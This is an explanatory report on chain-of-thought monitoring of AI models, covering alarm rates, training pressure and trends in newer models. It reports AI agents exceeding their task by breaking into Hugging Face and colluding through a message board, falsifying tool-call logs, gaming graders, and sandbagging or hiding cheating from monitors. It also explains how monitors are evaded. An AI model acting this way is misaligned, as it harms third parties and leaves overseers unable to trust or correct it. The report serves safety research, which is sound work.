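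A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. Yeadon and colleagues had 130 sound solutions, so one false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a developer would have to test the monitor on about 30,000 runs that contain no misbehaviour and get no false alarms. A large company has plenty of ordinary traffic for such a test, but someone would first have to establish that the traffic contains no misbehaviour.

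Companies can have a second, more thorough monitor check the first one's alarms before sending any to a person. If the second monitor clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, the 1% monitor's 10,000 false alarms shrink to about 100, and 85 or 86 of the 90 real cases remain. OpenAI's system of probes, reviewer models and investigative agents seems to work this way. These figures only hold if the two monitors don't make the same mistakes.

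In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that CoT monitoring offers little practical protection because detecting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions. He is right about the difference, but his conclusion goes too far. A company that can review 190 alarms can use a monitor with a very low false positive rate, and even the worse monitor in the example reduces a million runs to about 10,000 worth reviewing.

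The example also treats each harmful run as a separate event. If many copies of a model misbehave in the same way, catching one of them may be enough, so a company can set a stricter alarm threshold and accept lower recall. But test scores can overstate how reliable a monitor would be against a determined adversary.

### What the agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. On 8 July, agents set up an improvised message board, which about 1,200 of them eventually used. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

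OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for six days with access to about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The reasoning was mostly readable, and often blunt. Agents recognised in their CoTs that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group work out how the test was scored, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They also wrote openly about wanting to fool the automated scorer. In its technical report, OpenAI also calls the models "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception. Some passages were harder to follow, and Wijk and colleagues mark fragments whose meaning they weren't sure of.

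The record of the agents' actions was less trustworthy in places. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had falsified, so the log didn't match what had really run. All the cases they saw were small tests, though they couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received, but neither explains the difference. If agents can falsify part of the action record, a monitor that also reads their reasoning has a clear advantage.

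The agents made no comparable effort to falsify their CoTs, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. The investigators don't know why. They suggest that the models may be unconcerned about anyone reading their CoTs because OpenAI tries not to train on them, but the agents may also have learned something about how such scorers normally work. If the first explanation is right, the openness that made this incident easy to reconstruct depends on how OpenAI trains its models.

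The transcripts were readable, but so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. An automated search found falsified tool calls in 96 transcripts but missed several others, including those of the agent that had started the main message board. Estimates of the share of agents that wanted to tamper with their transcripts ranged from 20% to around 50%, depending on how strictly the classifier interpreted the question.

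Raising an alarm is easier than investigating, because it doesn't require a complete count. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, 1,200 used the board. A monitor that detected the problem in only 10% of them would have flagged about 120. The attack is a poor example of the one-in-ten-thousand problem, because the misbehaviour was common and the agents described it in plain words.

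### Why nobody read it in time

OpenAI says its CoT monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents, and much less on research workloads such as training and evaluation. The attack began in a research workload. Monitoring presumably seemed less urgent there because the agents had no customers to harm and were supposed to be sealed off.

The CoTs also contained earlier warning signs, which OpenAI found after the attack when it reviewed reasoning from the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible. Cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had increased as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about as frequent but become more serious.

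Besides lacking CoT monitoring, OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a conventional security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, the day before the attack began.

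OpenAI has said that its CoT monitor would probably have caught the activity. Its technical report goes further, claiming that the system deployed by late August "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim about detection is believable because many agents were involved and they reasoned openly. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. The published outside investigation doesn't confirm the claim either, because the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. A page would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run, which didn't happen on 27 June.

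It is also unclear how much reading the CoT would have helped. OpenAI offers coding customers an automatic reviewer that checks tool calls needing elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI wasn't using it in these evaluations either, but in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The incident is strong evidence that companies should monitor research workloads, but only moderate evidence that they need to read the CoT to do so.

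### Coverage since the attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has scrutinised CoTs much more since the attack and has also watched tool use and actions more closely. As of 26 August, OpenAI aimed to cover every workload in which a model has tools, and by November it reported having done so for internal deployments.

Wider coverage still has to be checked. Davies and Bearman note that red-teaming has found weaknesses in monitor coverage, citing METR's work on OpenAI's internal monitoring as an example. A company's list of monitored workloads can also become outdated as researchers start new kinds of experiments.

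OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't prove an alert false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Staff would therefore need proof to continue an activity rather than to stop it, the reverse of what happened on 27 June.

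Such a rule depends on a low false positive rate. If there were a million runs a day and the monitor sent 100 false alerts, responders would get one about every 14 minutes and would usually have two open at once. At 10,000 false alerts, they would get one about every nine seconds and would have to pause research almost continuously or start dismissing alerts without reading them.

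## What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning?

If training rewards a model for some chains of thought (CoTs) over others, the model can learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it. Researchers call any such reward signal "optimisation pressure". The pressure is direct when the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) reads the CoT, and indirect when the grader sees only the output but the reward still changes the CoT. Developers can avoid direct pressure by hiding the CoT from graders, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders read it. Indirect pressure is harder to avoid because much of it comes from ordinary training.

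### Penalising suspect thoughts

A developer that catches its model planning to cheat might run the monitor during training and deduct reward for every suspicious thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025) studied this approach. The models exploited flaws in the tests for coding tasks, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. Access to the CoT made the cheating easier to catch, but a model trained against the CoT monitor could learn to keep cheating while its CoT revealed less. In a conference talk, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker still describes CoT monitoring as highly effective at catching misbehaviour during the training and deployment of frontier models, but possibly fragile.

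The penalty can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating. Suppose the invoice agent is learning to fix bugs. It earns one point if the tests pass and loses one if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its CoT. The bugs are hard, so honest attempts succeed only one time in five.

| What the agent does | Average points from the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
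| Tries honestly to fix the bug | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats, with reasoning the monitor accepts | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first the penalty reduces cheating, because open cheating now earns less than honest work. But the agent's attempts vary, and sooner or later it may change the test after writing something the monitor accepts. That attempt earns a full point, the same as a real repair. The training algorithm uses only the points, so it makes both more likely, and the hidden cheat succeeds five times as often as a real repair. Doubling the penalty wouldn't help, because the hidden cheat never incurs it.

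*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports this sequence in an experiment inspired by one of Baker and colleagues' environments. A small open-weight model wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests for each program. It was rewarded for passing those two, so it could cheat by writing code that worked only for them. The hidden third test checked whether the program did what the task asked.

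When the researchers added a monitor's verdict to the reward, cheating fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor, and it went back to cheating. The researchers had first trained the model on some examples of cheating so that it would explore both options. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what training does once a model tries a hidden cheat, but not about how often a model would come up with one unaided.

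In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the same group (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in the same way and picked out a version that cheated often and hid it well. It cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. The monitor also flagged 2.9% of the attempts that involved no cheating, so flagged attempts were slightly less likely to involve cheating than unflagged ones. Because the researchers deliberately selected a bad case, it shouldn't be read as a typical outcome.

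Measures of how good the reasoning looks can fail to show a drop in the monitor's accuracy. In the earlier paper, an AI judge scored CoTs from zero to four for legibility and coverage. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward raised coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 on the Python tasks and from 2.13 to 3.27 on a set of maths problems, while legibility stayed close to four. Yet the monitor became less accurate on both sets of tasks. A developer tracking only legibility and coverage would have thought its model was becoming easier to oversee.

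### When the grader sees only the answer

Hiding the CoT from the grader removes direct pressure on it, but the CoT can still become harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues also ran their maths experiment without any monitor in the reward, using a deliberately flawed grader that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The model learned to write what looked like real working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, although nothing had penalised the model for revealing the exploit.

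Flawed graders are common because developers can't write perfect checks for complicated work. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the effect of such graders directly. They trained two copies of each of three open-weight models. One copy received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a reward for something else. Neither reward depended on the CoT.

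| Instruction | What the flawed reward paid for | How often the models did it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the response from Gemini over the one from Claude | 93% to 100% |
| Write code that passes all the tests | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 59% to 67% |

A monitor that read the CoTs flagged only 18% of this behaviour on average. In the first task, models wrote about staying within the limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. In the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". In their CoTs, the models mostly discussed what the prompt had asked for, but training had shaped their answers to earn the reward.

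A better monitor helped only a little. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the score (a variant of g-mean²) by just 0.09 on average, with no gain on the task about favouring Gemini. Anwar and colleagues prove a general limit that helps explain this. Compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the CoT with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy from adding the CoT is at most

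√(2 × I),

where I is the information the CoT carries about the misbehaviour beyond what the prompt already reveals. It is measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If the CoT carries 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points, however capable the monitor is. When training strips information out of the CoT, a developer can't get it back by buying a smarter reader.

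Yan and Hewitt's tasks are a hard test for CoT monitoring because the behaviour needs hardly any reasoning, so the necessity argument doesn't apply. Their rewards were also more perverse than a typical mistake, since few developers would build a grader that rewards only code that fails a test. But the damage didn't depend on the reward contradicting the prompt. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt and kept rewarding long answers, the average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19.

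Results have been more encouraging with accurate graders. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on maths, code, science and instruction-following tasks, rewarding only correct, properly formatted answers. They tested how well a monitor could tell when a hint or another intervention had influenced the model, and scored it by g-mean². The best scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.09.

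The improvement depended heavily on the training data. Instruction-following tasks and varied data helped most, while science training made one of the models harder to monitor on code tasks and in a test for sandbagging. Gains in ability often didn't coincide with gains in monitorability. Xiong and colleagues also found that the models became more predictable and attended more to the prompt, but didn't rely more on their written reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may mention a planted hint more often, which would raise its score on these tests without making it more likely to reveal a plan of its own.

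Training on outcomes alone can make a model's chain of thought (CoT) easier or harder to monitor, and the quality of the grader seems to matter a great deal. An honest CoT is compatible with a high reward when the grader rewards what the prompt requests, but the two conflict when it rewards something else. This is a problem for safety because training with a flawed grader is also how a model learns to cheat.

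### Spillover, compression and inherited habits

Ordinary training that shapes what a model says to users can also change its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues explain that largely the same weights produce both the CoT and the answer. If training teaches a model never to mention a subject in its answers, it may also stop mentioning it in its CoT. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training on outputs alone led to obfuscated reasoning, even on tasks the model hadn't been trained on.

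Human preferences can have a similar effect. If people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, they may give lower marks when the reasoning is unpleasant. A reward model trained on those ratings may then pass the preference on to the model, even if the reward model never sees a CoT itself. The Frontier Model Forum similarly declines to recommend that companies publish raw CoTs, because publication would create pressure to clean them up.

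Fixing flawed training tasks can also put pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer who uses a CoT monitor to find and fix these tasks may select for less revealing CoTs over several rounds of training. Suppose the monitor exposes 80 of 100 flawed tasks because the model writes about the flaw. After the developer fixes those 80, the next model trains on the remaining 20, where the previous model cheated without saying so. This matters more than it did in 2025 because OpenAI now monitors all its frontier training runs. Leaving known flaws in place would not be much better.

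Developers also have a reason to shorten the CoT, since every token costs money and takes time. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained a large open-weight model to reach correct answers with less reasoning. On difficult science questions, its average CoT shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. An AI judge gave each CoT a single score from zero to four for legibility and coverage combined.

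| Questions | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The scores fell on all three sets of questions and were still falling when training stopped, though the drop was mild given that the model had cut about two thirds of its sentences. The scores also measure the quality of the text, and a short remark such as "they probably won't check" could matter far more to a monitor than its length suggests. A reward for brevity gives the model no reason to keep such a remark if it doesn't help with the answer.

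Finally, a model can pick up habits from the text it is trained on. Developers often begin a new model's reasoning training with examples written by earlier models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) warns that the new model may then learn an older one's uninformative reasoning, including flaws nobody noticed. Redwood does not report measuring this effect, so it remains a plausible concern. There is firmer evidence that text can teach concealment. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a customer-service model was trained, without any reward, on invented documents about hiding product defects and about the monitoring of its reasoning. The model then denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, and a CoT monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

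### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI normally withholds the CoT from automated graders during reinforcement learning, but in May 2026 it disclosed that some graders had received it. The company found the mistake after building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it on past training. Anthropic had reported similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes them, drawing on Anthropic's system cards and risk reports.

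| Model | Cause | Share of training affected | Assessed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | Some graders had access to the CoT | 1.5% of training attempts | OpenAI found no substantial loss of monitorability |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | A technical error | About 8% of training episodes | Redwood has significantly less confidence in the models' reasoning |
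| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | A separate, earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Redwood thinks an effect on behaviour is still plausible |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Apparently unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure | No figure | No separate estimate |

OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking its accident did little harm. Letting the graders see the CoT had no easily measurable effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

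Redwood Research, which saw a draft of the disclosure and discussed it with OpenAI, mostly agreed. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is that training may have had a small effect on something important. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in every million (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its CoT stayed the same, in which case a general monitorability score wouldn't change.

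Whether so few examples could have this effect depends on the scale of the training, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. Two graders that can't see the CoT, and differ only in their prompts, might disagree about 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the CoT changed 1% of the scores. If it did, and if a weak signal spread over many examples works like a strong signal on a few, the pressure would equal full grading of up to

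1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

Redwood thinks this may be more training than almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines has used. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the pressure didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. But OpenAI didn't measure rare remarks about misaligned goals. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such remarks, or something similarly concerning.

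Even then, Redwood expects that the CoT would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Losing early evidence about the model's goals would matter more, because a developer needs that evidence to correct the model or decide not to build a successor from its outputs.

Anthropic exposed the CoT to graders in a larger share of its training, and did so more than once. Redwood argues that the 8% error would have been easy to find. A check of 100 random samples of what the graders received would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one exposed CoT. The same check would have missed the smaller error on Opus 4.6 at least 99% of the time. For such errors, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the CoT and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set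 up.

Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on CoT monitorability, so the company had less reason to prioritize this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects spillover more than the accidents, because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. If he is right, a developer could strictly enforce a ban on grading the CoT and still end up with a less informative CoT.

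### The monitorability tax

A developer may have to give up some performance or money to keep a model's reasoning informative. This loss is called the monitorability tax. One example is the extra computing cost of using a smaller model that reasons for longer. A developer also incurs the tax if it releases an earlier version of a model because later training made the CoT less informative, an option Korbak and colleagues suggest. The Forum gives the example of rejecting a change to the training algorithm that would make a model slightly more capable but much less legible.

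In the compression experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained the compressed model further to make its CoT informative again. They measured how much of the lost score came back and how much of the token savings disappeared.

| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token saving given up |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 18% |
| AIME | 24% | 28% |

On the science questions, the model regained more than half of what it had lost and kept four fifths of the saving. On competition maths, it regained only a quarter and gave up more of the saving. The tax therefore depends on the task, and a single average could hide tasks where it is high. The figures also don't account for the extra training.

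Davies and Bearman point out that each company may hesitate to accept even a low tax without some assurance that its competitors will do the same.

### The case for training the reasoning anyway

Process supervision rewards a model for how it reasons as well as for the result. It could teach a model to use valid steps or to reason in safer ways. It could also help with work whose result nobody can check in time. For example, if an agent writes a 20-year safety plan for a chemical plant, its developer can't wait 20 years to grade the outcome, but an expert could grade the steps of the argument today.

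The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to avoid training CoTs to "look nice", but only when all else is equal. It accepts that process supervision might be the right approach even if it makes CoTs less monitorable. Korbak and colleagues agree that a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability, and they warn that a firm promise to preserve the CoT in its present form could block better safety methods. This is a serious argument, because successful training would prevent misbehaviour that a monitor can only catch.

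If a model's reasoning looks more honest after a developer rewards honest-looking reasoning, the model may have improved or it may have learned what to write. The developer can't tell which by reading more of its CoTs and needs evidence from outside the training, like the hidden third test in the Python experiment. That test showed that the model really did cheat less during the first 400 steps, so a developer that stopped there would have gained something from the penalty. It also showed that the cheating later came back, and the developer could not have known when to stop from the monitor's verdicts alone.

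## Are newer models harder to monitor?

OpenAI reports that its newest models are harder to monitor through their chains of thought (CoTs) than the models they replaced. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also found that the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the frontier models it tests. There is much less evidence about other developers' models, but it points the same way. It is less clear how much monitorability declines when nobody has asked a model to hide anything.

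### Two proxies

Researchers track two abilities as early signs that models are becoming harder to monitor. CoT controllability is how often a model succeeds in shaping its CoT as instructed, for example by avoiding a certain word. No-CoT capability is how hard a task the model can do without writing any reasoning. A model with high controllability could leave out the incriminating parts of its reasoning, and a model with high no-CoT capability has less need to write them down.

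Neither ability is the same as monitorability. Suppose the invoice agent could write its reasoning in rhyme whenever a user asked. It would score high on controllability, but a monitor would catch it as easily as before if it still wrote "they probably won't check" when nobody asked for rhyme. Another agent might have no control over its CoT, and so look safer on the proxy, but be harder to monitor because training had taught it not to mention the tampering.

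The proxies are popular partly because researchers can easily measure them using any question with a checkable answer. Testing monitorability directly requires many examples of a model misbehaving, and a well-behaved model produces few.

### Controllability from March to September 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers from three universities released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the CoT. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome". The score is the share of CoTs that comply.

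The researchers tested how well 13 reasoning models follow instructions about their chains of thought. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4%, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither account explains the difference. Most models scored below 10%, but they scored between 38% and 69% when the instructions applied to their answers.

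The models generally understood what they had to do. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", but it used the word, remarked on the slip, and then used it four more times. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning reduced that control, as did reinforcement learning, which reduced it by more than a factor of ten in one small open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

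OpenAI then began reporting controllability in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each new model. The scores rose sharply within a few model generations.

| Model | Length of the CoTs | Share of CoTs controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
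| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.4 card and the other three from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Only scores at the same length are comparable, because longer CoTs are harder to control. Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, so part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may come from length, but length can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 60.9%.

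Astra's control over its chain of thought improved on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reports. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described a sunlit desk and then answered correctly, so the example shows its ability to answer without a chain of thought that works through the question as much as it shows its control. UK AISI separately tested its own constraint, which Astra followed in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

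*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, adds that the comparison at equal lengths understates the change, because Astra can compress its reasoning and fit more of its work into the short CoTs that it controls well. It also notes that Anthropic's Claude models previously had much more control over their CoTs than OpenAI's models did, so Astra has overtaken its predecessors and caught up with Claude.

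### Half an hour of mathematics in one pass

UK AISI also measured how hard a competition maths problem each model could solve in a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Sol's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes, almost nine times as long.

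Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which UK AISI warns could have inflated its score. OpenAI separately found that Astra could do a much larger set of tasks without a CoT, including tasks where it must immediately give a number and so can't reason in the answer instead. This supports the direction of UK AISI's result but not its size. The LessWrong commentary estimates a horizon of five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability, so a large part of the jump is unexplained if the measurement is right. Outsiders can't easily check the result because OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra that skips reasoning.

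Thirty minutes of competition maths isn't equivalent to thirty minutes of planning sabotage, and nobody has published a way to convert between the two. But the architectural argument for monitoring applies only to plans too long for a model to work out without writing out its reasoning, and that category is getting smaller.

### How well monitors did on Astra

OpenAI also tested Astra's monitorability directly, using the suite by Guan and colleagues with Sol as the monitor. At most CoT lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when it read only the CoT and when it saw everything. When it saw only actions, it did better on Astra. Some of that improvement is real, since in two environments Astra more often acknowledged in its answers what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra leaked the same confidential figures as Sol and scored better only because it hid them less skilfully.

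CoT monitorability fell mostly because Astra's CoTs are shorter and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments. This comparison helps explain the fall, but a CoT monitor in use can only read what the model writes. At the medium reasoning setting, where Astra's CoTs are much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

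CoT length only partly explains why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In tests on destructive actions and health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its CoTs were as long as Sol's. The researchers had changed something that shifted Astra's answers, but its CoT gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more plainly described getting round a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but it makes cheating harder to detect, although a monitor could be adapted to recognise it.

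UK AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It also found that users did not consistently receive summaries of the reasoning. On long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of the summaries were missing, which would have left anyone outside OpenAI who relied on them with little to monitor.

### When OpenAI asked Astra to evade detection

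OpenAI's second group of tests measured what models could do when instructed to misbehave and, in some conditions, to avoid getting caught.

| What Astra had to do | What the monitor saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge | CoT only | Caught under 11% of the affected answers (nearly 100% for Sol) |
| Underperform on software engineering tasks | CoT only | Caught none |
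| Sabotage reconstructed OpenAI services | Everything | Caught nearly all successful attempts |
| Attack an off-limits decoy system | Everything | Caught all successful attacks |
| Secretly solve a maths problem that needs a long CoT | Everything | Always detected the hidden work |

The monitors did well when Astra had to take an incriminating action or reason at length, but badly on sandbagging, where the model only has to do worse than it could. A deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest failure, so the CoT may hold the only evidence. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This also weakens the inability argument, which depends on the model having tried its best in the tests.

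Part of the weakness predates Astra. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on dangerous-knowledge questions, even when the models weren't instructed to hide it. In the sabotage tests, the specialised high-recall monitor caught nearly everything, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the production system's most urgent kind of alert.

OpenAI infers from the maths result that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and that the risk is therefore largely limited to harmful tasks that don't require a CoT. The LessWrong commentary objects that a model could use its CoT for the innocent-looking parts of a plan. OpenAI's maths tasks don't rule this out, because the forbidden part was the maths itself, which the monitor was looking for.

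Monitorability tests can also give falsely high scores. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but asking it to be more monitorable brought no improvement. A misaligned model that can make itself less monitorable could reason normally whenever it recognised a test and reveal less elsewhere.

The trend appears to continue with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model evades CoT monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

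### Other developers' models

Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is more challenging to monitor than its past models, but that its CoT was free of spontaneous obfuscation. They also report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos-class models, its most powerful. Together with OpenAI's figures, these statements suggest that three companies have noticed the same problem, but without a common benchmark they can't show whose models have become harder to monitor by the largest margin.

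UK AISI is better placed to compare models, because it tests frontier models before release and doesn't build them. In May 2026 it predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published on 2 December, reported that many of the properties the institute had tracked since then were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A prediction supported by later results is stronger evidence of a general trend than one company's results for one model. But this evidence concerns the properties that monitoring relies on, not how much misbehaviour monitors missed.

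### Four causes across a model's life

OpenAI's explanation for Astra is that the model became more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) examines the causes in more detail by studying how four parts of a model's development affect the two proxies.

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Improves reasoning without a CoT |
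| Some changes of architecture | Improve reasoning without a CoT |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the CoT |
| Training on text written by other models | Can increase control over the CoT |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Researchers measure its quality by perplexity, which is low when the model predicts well. For a text of N tokens, in which the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N,

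perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if the probability is one in four, the perplexity is 4. Intuitively, lower perplexity might go with more silent reasoning because human writing often skips steps. To predict the next line of a terse proof well, a model has to work out the missing steps within a single pass.

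The effect of reinforcement learning is more surprising, because the March study had found the opposite. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its CoT grew during this stage of training. The March result came from a small model trained only on maths, while a frontier model also learns to deal with users, tools and other agents. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that a model's reasoning is increasingly mixed with communication that the developer has to supervise, which would make the private CoT harder to separate from the trained output. If so, the cause would be a form of the spillover that Korbak and colleagues warned about. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the CoT was involved.

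A model trained on text in which an earlier model obeyed instructions about its own reasoning may learn to do the same. The LessWrong commentary suggests that a model could also learn about the monitoring itself, because pretraining data now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading CoTs.

Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that scaling models up will make them harder to monitor through their CoTs. A developer can choose its architecture and filter its data, but better pretraining and more reinforcement learning are the main ways it makes models more capable, so avoiding those two causes would mean giving up much of the progress in capability. The link between the proxies and actual evasion is weaker. According to Inc. Russia's coverage of the study, models with more control over their CoTs were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

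### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

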